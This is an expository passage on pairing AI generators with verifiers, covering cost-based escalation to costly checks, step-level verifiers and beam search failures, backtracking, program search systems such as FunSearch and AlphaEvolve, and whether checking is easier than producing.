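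Combining many judgements can be very expensive. VentureBeat's *Less is more* put the cost at about $650 for one AIME question, with 200 answers, 50 checks of each answer and about 130 million tokens in total. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks lowered the cost to $12.

### Sending doubtful cases to a costly check

A system can save money by reserving its most reliable check for the candidates that need it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues study a system in which a cheap evaluator scores each candidate between 0 and 1. The system then accepts the candidate, rejects it, or pays for a costly evaluator, which they treat as always right.

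Suppose the score is calibrated, meaning that a share w of the candidates with score w are correct. Let the costly check cost c, a false acceptance cost A and a false rejection cost R. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − w)A, and rejecting has an expected cost of wR. When the check is cheap enough to be worth using at all, the best policy has two thresholds:

- reject if w is below c/R
- accept if w is above 1 − c/A
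- otherwise use the costly check

With c = 1, A = 20 and R = 5, the system rejects candidates that score below 0.2, accepts those above 0.95 and sends the rest to the full check. Calibration alone does not make the evaluator's score useful, because only scores close to 0 or 1 avoid that check. If half of all candidates are correct, an evaluator that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every candidate still needs the full check.

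Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It sends a small random share of the cases where the weak evaluator is confident to the strong check, because otherwise it could not detect that the weak evaluator had started accepting wrong answers. They prove that both error rates stay close to chosen targets over a long enough run, whatever the quality of the weak evaluator.

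On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move with the strong evaluator, which takes more compute, solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The weak evaluator alone solved 33.6%. Combining the two, with error targets of 1%, solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks. On the hardest MATH problems, where the weak evaluator's scores were less decisive, the combined system lost more accuracy and saved fewer checks. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while the strong evaluator alone reached 63.5% with 2.8.

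The algorithm controls the false acceptance rate f, not precision. The odds rule implies that a developer with a cruder generator must set a lower target for f to keep the same precision, and more candidates then go to the resource-intensive check.

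## Checking partial solutions during search

The Sudoku system checked every move, but most of the evaluators described so far judge only finished answers. On a long task, a crude generator almost never produces a correct answer, so such an evaluator usually has none to select. A step evaluator judges partial solutions, which lets the system discard a mistake soon after the generator makes it.

### From q^L to L/q

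Suppose a solution has L steps, and the generator gets each one right with probability q if the earlier ones are right. The whole solution is then right with probability

p = q^L

If a generator gets each step of an L-step solution right with independent probability q, the whole solution is right with probability q^L. With q = 0.5 and L = 20, that is about one in a million. A system that checks only finished solutions has to generate about a million of them, or 21 million steps, for each success. With a perfect step evaluator, the system can retry each step until it gets a right one. That takes 1/q proposals per step on average, so the whole solution takes an average of L/q, or 40.

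| q | L | Whole solutions that are right | Steps generated, final check only | Steps generated, perfect step evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 273 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 165 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 3.8 million | 111 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 in a million | 21 million | 40 |

Even with a limit of nine tries per step, the system completes all 20 steps in the last row 96% of the time.

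Step checking also makes evaluator errors less damaging, because the odds rule applies to q instead of p. If an evaluator accepts everything correct and 1% of everything wrong, only about one in 10,000 of the whole solutions it accepts from the last row is right. When the same evaluator checks each step, 99% of the steps it accepts are right, and 82% of finished solutions contain no mistake, provided that its errors at different steps are independent.

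These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator can judge a step from the problem and the steps before it. The second is that the generator can still finish any partial solution the evaluator accepts, with a chance of at least q at every later step. A Sudoku move can follow the rules and still make the puzzle unsolvable, and a line in a proof can be true but useless. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, rely on both assumptions and point out that the evaluator must therefore check for progress as well as logical errors.

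### How many calls a step evaluator saves

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts how often an algorithm must call the generator. Its perfect step evaluator accepts a partial solution exactly when some valid solution begins with it. In the simplest example, the generator writes D random bits and only the string of all zeros is valid. Checking only finished strings takes D × 2^D calls on average, and checking each bit takes 2D, as in the last row of the table.

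Botta and colleagues construct a task that no algorithm can solve efficiently without a step evaluator. The generator contains a secret string of D − 1 bits. It writes D − 1 bits at random, then chooses a last bit that makes the number of ones even if the first D − 1 bits match the secret, and odd otherwise. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones that this generator could have written. The generator's behaviour gives no clue to the secret until the algorithm guesses all of it, so the number of calls grows as 2^D.

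The same task shows why it matters that the *generator* can complete what the evaluator accepts. Any string shorter than D bits can be extended to one with an even number of ones, so an evaluator that fits Botta and colleagues' definition would accept every partial string and be no help. A useful evaluator would have to identify which strings this particular generator could still complete.

### Why a final check may not help with partial solutions

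Being able to check finished solutions efficiently does not guarantee that individual steps can be checked efficiently. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with logic circuits, where the task is to find a setting of the input switches that turns the output on. A complete setting is easy to check by running the circuit. Suppose we take a circuit with no known solution and add a switch that turns the output on by itself. Turning on that switch solves the new circuit. But if the generator's first step is to turn it off, the evaluator has to determine whether the original circuit has a solution, which is as hard as the original problem.

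Developers therefore usually train a separate step evaluator. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes two sources of training data. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 reasoning steps labelled by people. Math-Shepherd scores steps automatically. A model continues each partial solution several times, and the score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. This score depends on the generator as well as the step. A correct step gets a low score if the generator usually goes wrong afterwards, and a mistaken step can score above zero if a later error cancels it.

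### Beam search and the "Scaling Flaws" study

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once. At each step, the generator proposes K candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the best b. The generator then proposes K/b extensions of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They trained two kinds of step evaluator. One estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They kept K/b at 8 and measured coverage, which assumes a perfect choice among the finished solutions.

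With one finished solution per problem, beam search beat repeated sampling on both benchmarks, in one case by more than 20 points. Repeated sampling overtook it between 4 and 16 solutions, and with 32 it led by about 5 to 30 points. The next table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH.

| Level | Chance-of-success evaluator, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions | Step-correctness evaluator, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions |
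|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search lost the most on the harder problems, where step checking should help most. It did even worse on level 5 when the training data contained only levels 1 to 4.

Beam search had an advantage in this comparison because it did roughly eight times as much generation, producing about eight candidates for every step it kept. It still lost at 32 solutions, and its lead at one solution is partly due to the extra generation. But a single guided solution can go straight to the user, whereas someone has to pick the right one from eight independent samples.

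With b fixed at 8, raising the number of candidates per step, K, from 16 towards 128 did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues had the generator continue each partial solution up to 16 times, and counted it as valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, valid candidates were available at some step, but the evaluator ranked all of them too low to survive. The true share may be lower, because a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck in one of 16 tries, but most of the failures still seem to come from the evaluator's selection.

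On MATH, when the system kept eight candidates chosen nearly at random, at least one was valid 6.1 points more often than when it kept the evaluator's top eight. This may be because top-ranked candidates resemble each other and share the same mistake. Yu and colleagues measured the difference for individual selections, not for whole searches. They also did not try larger evaluators or more training data, either of which might lead the system to discard fewer good paths.

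A bad selection affects the rest of the search because every later candidate descends from the survivors. If each of 20 selections keeps a good path 97% of the time, the search still has one at the end only 54% of the time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if each step fails with probability at most ε, a search of L steps fails with probability at most Lε, even if failures at different steps are related. To guarantee 95% success over 20 steps, ε must be no more than 0.25%.

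A wider beam gives some protection against overrated candidates. According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), one such candidate can mislead a search that keeps a single path, while a beam of width w can tolerate up to w − 1. The protection is limited because every step of the search is biased towards overrated candidates, as best-of-N is.

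Guided search can still help when the system adjusts it to the problem. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* cites work by Snell and colleagues in which a model with this kind of search beat one 14 times its size, using a quarter of the extra compute that best-of-N needed. The table above is consistent with this, since at one solution per problem the gains were largest at the middle levels.

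### Accurate scores can still mislead a beam

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which beam search fails even though every score is exactly right. The generator writes 20 random bits. A string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all zeros, and nothing otherwise.

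The evaluator scores each partial string by the average reward of its random completions. The score is about 0.002 for strings that start with 1 and 0.001 for the others, so any beam of up to 512 strings soon contains only strings that start with 1. The system then returns a string with a reward of 0.002. If it had kept a string that starts with 0, the evaluator could later have guided it, one bit at a time, to a reward of 1. A method that picks each bit at random in proportion to the scores starts with 0 a third of the time, so its average reward is at least a third.

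Average scores measure how well the unaided generator would complete a partial solution, but beam search uses them to estimate how well the guided system would complete it. The difference between the two systems' performance is largest when the generator is crude.

### Backtracking

A system that can erase steps can tolerate some wrong selections. Botta and colleagues tested a simple version with a small language model trained on strings of matched brackets. They gave the model unusual beginnings on which it had already made mistakes, and it completed only 33% of them correctly. They then trained a very simple evaluator on 792 labelled strings, and it classified about 93% of new ones correctly. When the evaluator rejected a partial string, the system erased the last six symbols and replaced them with the ones the model rated most likely. With up to four corrections, 92% of the completions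 were right.

The gain was smaller when the 7B Code Llama wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking raised the share of distinct correct tests from 66.0% to 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Even with a perfect evaluator, the share reached only 71.9%, so the remaining failures came from the generator.

Rohatgi and colleagues replace these fixed rules with a random walk. At each point the system holds a partial solution and can do one of two things:

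- add a step, with a weight equal to the generator's probability of that step times the evaluator's score for the result
- erase the last step, with a weight equal to the score of the current partial solution

Suppose the evaluator mistakenly scores a dead end 0.5 but correctly scores every extension of it 0. A system that can only move forward is then stuck. In the random walk, erasing the last step has a weight of 0.5 and every extension has a weight of 0, so the next move erases that step.

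In the long run, the walk crosses each link between a partial solution and its extension equally often in both directions, so it visits an overrated partial solution more often but also leaves it more often. If the final check is exact, errors in the intermediate scores make the walk take longer but have no lasting effect on which finished solutions it visits most often.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score is within a constant factor of the true value, the number of moves grows roughly as L² for a solution of L steps. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution. Restarting it raises the total to about L³, but a small change to the method brings this back to L². Both totals are far more than the L/q needed with a perfect step evaluator, but far less than the exponential total needed when only finished solutions are checked.

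The constant-factor condition allows inaccurate scores, such as half or twice the correct value, but it rules out a score of 0 for a partial solution that could still succeed. A low average error is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose only one in a million of the generator's outputs gets the first half of a task right. An evaluator that gives no guidance on the second half can still have a tiny average error over the generator's outputs, because almost none of them reach the part where it fails. Developers who train a step evaluator on a crude generator's samples run into this problem, since those samples contain few good partial solutions beyond the early steps.

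In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues had a small model write sentences without the letter "e". The usual method blocks every token that contains the letter, which can force the model into an awkward phrase that it can't continue well. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences written with backtracking as more coherent. Across their experiments, the improvements mostly required more computation.

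### Learning a step evaluator for a weak generator

Balcan and colleagues study how reliable a weak generator can become with a step evaluator that must be learned. They assume that on a fraction γ of problems, the generator has a probability of at least α of producing a correct next step after any correct partial solution. Without the evaluator, it might complete a correct L-step solution only α^L of the time.

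During training, an expert points out the evaluator's mistakes. When the system is used, it proposes steps until the evaluator accepts one, then moves on to the next step. If it runs out of tries at some step, it answers "I don't know". The limit on tries grows only as (1/α) × log L, apart from constants.

A false rejection by the evaluator usually makes the system try again, and at worst leads it to answer "I don't know". After a false acceptance, though, the system builds on the mistake and may return a wrong solution. Balcan and colleagues prove that the share of problems answered wrongly depends only on how many false acceptances the evaluator can make while learning, and that the system never returns a wrong solution if the evaluator never makes a false acceptance.

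Avoiding every false acceptance can make learning very slow. Suppose one of 1,024 possible solutions is wrong, and the evaluator starts with no information about which one. If it must never accept the wrong one, it has to reject each solution until the expert confirms that solution is correct, which can take 1,023 false rejections. An evaluator allowed one false acceptance can instead accept every solution until the expert identifies the wrong one.

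The expert also has to correct the evaluator's own decisions, not just supply records of a perfect evaluator. A generator that reacts to feedback may respond to a false rejection with mistakes it would not otherwise make. A perfect evaluator never makes false rejections, so its records contain no examples of these mistakes.

The same guarantee covers a group of generators, as long as at least one of them has a probability α of producing the next step. For example, a generator that handles calculus and another that handles geometry can together solve a problem that neither can solve alone. These results are theoretical and assume that the evaluator chooses from a known set of rules, one of which is always right.

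### What each method needs from the evaluator

Tree search is more flexible than beam search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as proposing a step, checking partial progress, branching, pruning and continuing. Some versions can return to an earlier branch when the current one scores poorly. To decide when to return, the evaluator has to compare partial solutions of different lengths, whereas beam search compares only those at the same step.

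| Method | What the evaluator must do | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | Judge finished solutions | Affects one candidate and leaves the others alone |
| Retrying each step | Recognise a right next step and almost never accept a wrong one | A false acceptance ruins the solution, while a false rejection costs another try |
| Beam search | Rank at least one good path in the top b at every step | Losing the last good path ends the search |
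| Tree search with returns | Score short and long partial solutions on one scale | Wastes time on overrated branches, and may abandon good ones |
| Random walk with backtracking | Score every partial solution within a constant factor, and check finished ones exactly | Takes more moves |

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a form of beam search that takes a majority vote among the finished paths instead of returning the highest-scoring one. Voting makes the system less dependent on the final scores, but it cannot recover a path that the beam has already dropped.

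Whether step checking is worthwhile depends on how the evaluator's error rate per step compares with the generator's. Suppose the search loses its last good path at 1% of steps, and the generator always supplies a correct next step for the paths that remain good. Over 20 steps the search succeeds 82% of the time, while a generator with q = 0.5 would succeed alone about once in a million tries. Over 100 steps the search succeeds 37% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt by a generator with q = 0.99 and no evaluator.

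## How crude the generator can be in program search

Finished programs can guide a search much as partial solutions do, if the evaluator runs each one and gives it a numerical score. The system keeps the best programs so far and uses the generator to improve them. If a good program is L improvements away and each proposal makes the next improvement with probability q, the search takes about L/q proposals, the same as retrying each step with a perfect step evaluator. The generator then only needs to be good at small improvements. This calculation assumes that some small change always helps, and program-search systems include extra mechanisms for when none does.

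### FunSearch

A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, on a grid with three positions in each dimension. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, to look for larger cap sets.

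The researchers wrote the evaluator and a program skeleton. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. FunSearch rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gives every point the same value. It repeats these steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, and takes two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
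2. It puts the two in a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores it by the size of the cap set. It discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output.
5. The remaining programs join the island that supplied the prompt.

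Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This stops the whole search from getting stuck on one approach.

The results took on the order of a million samples from Codey, a Google code model that the researchers chose for speed over quality. They found that the exact choice of model made little difference. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that one related result took two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

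FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only in four of 140 runs. By the 3/p rule, repeating the experiment would take about 105 runs for a 95% chance of finding a set that size. Other problems were easier. When packing 5,000 items into bins as they arrived, a standard rule used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more.

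### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, needs the user to supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which the system draws earlier programs and a prompt from its database, and language models write changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the database. To keep a variety of approaches, AlphaEvolve uses islands or MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind.

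Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the two systems, which includes these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time for one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Rich context and feedback |
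| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest models |

Too much changed between the systems to tell which difference made stronger models useful. A likely reason is that a strong model can apply much more of its knowledge to a whole file with a detailed prompt than to a ten-line function inside a fixed skeleton.

For most of their mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the programs it evolves are themselves search procedures. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The language model only designs the procedure that generates those candidates, so the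 procedure can be very crude. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36.

### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The test problem was to find a function with a fixed total area whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the strong one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it cost 7% to 13% as much if the calls were of similar length. Running the cheapest model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars.

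That comparison leaves out the evaluator, which also has to run twice as often. Let a call cost g_c with the cheap model and g_s with the strong one, and let each evaluation cost v. If the cheap model needs r times as many calls, it is cheaper overall when r(g_c + v) < g_s + v, or

v < (g_s − r·g_c) / (r − 1)

Suppose a call costs 1.5 cents with the cheap model and 30 cents with the strong one. If the cheap model needs twice as many calls (r = 2), it is still the better choice when an evaluation costs less than 27 cents. With r = 5, the limit falls to about 6 cents. Georgiev and colleagues found that r tends to be larger on harder problems, so a strong model is most worth paying for when the problem is hard and the evaluator is slow.

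The cheap model failed on some problems. One was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, which is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

A mixture of models sometimes did better than the strong model alone. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though usually worse, add variety. The condition for mixing independent generators does not apply directly here because each proposal changes the population that later calls draw from, as *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) points out. A strange, low-scoring program from the weaker model can still be useful if the strong model later builds on it.

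*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) divided the work by type of edit. A small model made the local improvements to single programs, which were about 90% of the changes. A larger model was given good programs of several different kinds and prompted to propose something unlike any of them. The system got the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks, at $4.50 to $12.50 per task. Earlier systems cost $15 to $30 with frontier models. Their scores came from published runs, and LEVI also stores programs differently, so the savings may not all come from the division of work.

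A fairer test of the generator changes only the model. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on eight tasks. Every model started from the same population and made 300 proposals per run. Models that gave better answers without evolution generally scored higher after it, but some that were about equal without evolution had very different final scores. On a route-planning problem with 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept finding slightly shorter routes, while Mistral 7B produced new routes that were no shorter.

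How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as its initial ability did. This is partly built into the measure, since a run with more improvements tends to end with a higher score. Still, it fits the L/q calculation, in which the generator's chance of improving an existing program matters more than its chance of writing a good one from scratch. Some cheap models are good at improving programs, and they sometimes beat stronger models.

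### Does the evolutionary machinery help?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether a much simpler search would do as well. They compared three methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second, independent sampling, drew 2,000 programs from the model and kept the best. The third, sequential sampling, generated programs in rounds of 20, each time showing the model three random programs from the previous round that had run successfully, and restarted after ten rounds. Neither of the two simple methods gave preference to high-scoring programs in its prompts.

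Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected the totals. Both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten programming tasks with 50 programs each. But these results are weak evidence about crude generators, because only the search was crude in both methods, and the generator was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time.

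In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) reply that these baselines do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and that a search almost as simple can do better. Hill Sampling draws 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, keeps the best edit if it scores at least as well as that program, and repeats. They used three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, one for each problem. The table compares their best results with those of Gideoni and colleagues.

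| Method | Circle packing (higher is better) | Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | Erdős overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | 1.1584 | 0.38092 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 | 1.1095 | 0.3810 |
| Independent sampling | 2.632 | 1.1237 | 0.3811 |
| Sequential sampling | 2.63590 | 1.1178 | 0.3812 |
| Hill Sampling | 2.63598 | 1.1095 | 0.38090 |

Hill Sampling beat both baselines on two problems with much smaller models, but did worse than either on sums and differences of sets. Its budget also differed from theirs. The circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about 7,200 programs, and the Erdős result took about 36,000 programs.

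Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, using the same models and number of programs for both. Hill Sampling did clearly better on circle packing and found the best single solution to the Erdős problem, while the methods were about level on sets. The researchers then tried many additions on the Erdős problem, including archives of good programs and ways to encourage variety, but none gave a significant improvement.

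Building on the best program so far may matter more when the generator is weak. With independent sampling, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2% of the best circle packing, which left little for a search to add. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept finding better programs throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals.

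Smith's experiment gives less support to elaborate loops. It used a language model to write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, and compared ten versions of an iterative research loop with independent draws from the same model and prompt. Seven of the ten did not beat the independent draws. The full system, with written hypotheses and predictions, did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt, so it was much like Hill Sampling.

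These comparisons also depend on the budget, so a ranking at one budget, such as $20, may not hold at another. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods with many combinations of separate starts and iterations. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single start ranked best with forty.

### What the representation contributes

FunSearch's model was crude only compared with larger language models, since it had learned common patterns from a large body of code. Genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs by random changes, needs a researcher to design suitable changes for each kind of problem.

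The skeleton also made the model's task easier. Because it skips any point that would complete a line, every priority function that runs properly produces a valid cap set. The same model would probably fail almost every time if it had to list 512 valid points directly. The success rate p therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the model, so changing the form can make an inadequate generator good enough.

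People usually choose the representation, and their choice can matter more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with an inequality that limits how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. Earlier work had reached a bound of 0.3523 with candidate functions built from the first four terms of a series. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved it to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one from searching within the old formulation.

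FunSearch's work on cap sets in very high dimensions followed a similar course. It first raised a lower bound on their growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program it had found and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Most of the gain came from the smaller search space, while the evaluator and generator stayed much the same.

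A bad representation can limit every method equally. In the problem about sums and differences of sets, Beck and colleagues' starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. Every method they tried stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. They reached 99% of that score after removing the starting program, telling the model that good sets are sparse, and switching to another 20-billion-parameter model. Because they made these changes together, the starting program may not account for the whole difference.

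Once a program has the right structure, an ordinary numerical optimizer may be able to tune its constants, using less compute than a language model. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues studied 121 runs of four evolutionary systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the numerical constants with only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. The most common edits in these runs were changes to constants, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

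### What the prompt and the score contribute

One sentence in the prompt can change what a generator finds. On one version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the grid's q² points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of q^(3/2) points, and later matched the known result.

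Expert hints that help one system may not help another. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the same hints to their two baselines, both did worse. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent errors that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

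The evaluator's score can also guide the search. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. An evaluator could count the touching pairs, but most small movements leave that count unchanged, so the count gives no basis for choosing among them. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. The perfect solutions are the same under both scores, but the distance-based score raises q by rewarding movements in the right direction. The same reasoning applies to STOKE's partial credit for correct bits in the wrong register.

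A generator can also gather information by running experiments before it submits a program to the evaluator. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language model write and run its own experiments, and compared this with an otherwise identical system without them. They used three inexpensive models on bin packing and factory scheduling. The experiments led to better programs with every model, even though the evaluator's test cases were hidden and the model had to invent its own. The system with experiments also needed far fewer formal evaluations to match the final quality of the version without them.

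Designing good guidance can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, usually set up a mathematical problem in a few hours or less.

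## Whether checking is easier than producing

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work on problems whose answers a program can score. Many AI researchers expect such problems to be common because they believe judging an answer is generally easier than finding one. This belief has mathematical, everyday and scientific versions, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mathematical version of this question is whether P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. For example, testing one setting of a logic circuit with 100 input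 switches takes a single run of the circuit, but there are about 10^30 settings.

That example also shows why easy checking may not be enough. If only one setting works, a generator that guesses at random needs about 4 × 10^30 guesses by the 3/p rule.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike gives everyday examples of checking being easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike also lists exceptions. Buyers can't judge a food supplement without laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what their labels claim. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours.

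For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, random choices would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviews carried information. But with 77% agreement, each committee would still reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since reviewers can share mistakes, as language-model judges do.

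### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned the claim into a prediction about AI. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
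2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. A system can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the solution's true quality.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most from many training steps that each carry a lot of information. The same five properties also help a system that searches without training. Fast, parallel checks shorten the search, accurate checks keep precision high, and a ranking lets an evolutionary search pick out small improvements. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size is a problem with all five properties. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

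"Law" is a strong word for this claim. Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, but as Wei notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Finding the key to a well-designed cipher has the first four properties but is still infeasible, because a nearly correct key does no better than a random one. The claim therefore depends heavily on the fifth property and on which tasks count as solvable.

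Wei also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years.

People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. If the preparation takes time B and the system then checks M candidates in time v each, the average time per candidate is B/M + v. This favours crude generators because they need many candidates, which makes B/M small. Ten hours spent writing tests adds only 12 seconds per candidate if the system checks 3,000 of them. To write an answer key, someone has to solve the problem first, so answer keys are useful for training and benchmarks but not for open problems.

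### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people read too much into P ≠ NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the conjecture is that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*. Everyday examples have a similar bias. Few people would watch a sport they couldn't follow, and people prefer to delegate work they can judge.

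For other problems, producing can be easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no checker can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. If such a checker existed, a program could run it on its own code, then loop forever if the result was "halts" and stop if the result was "doesn't halt". The checker would be wrong about that program.

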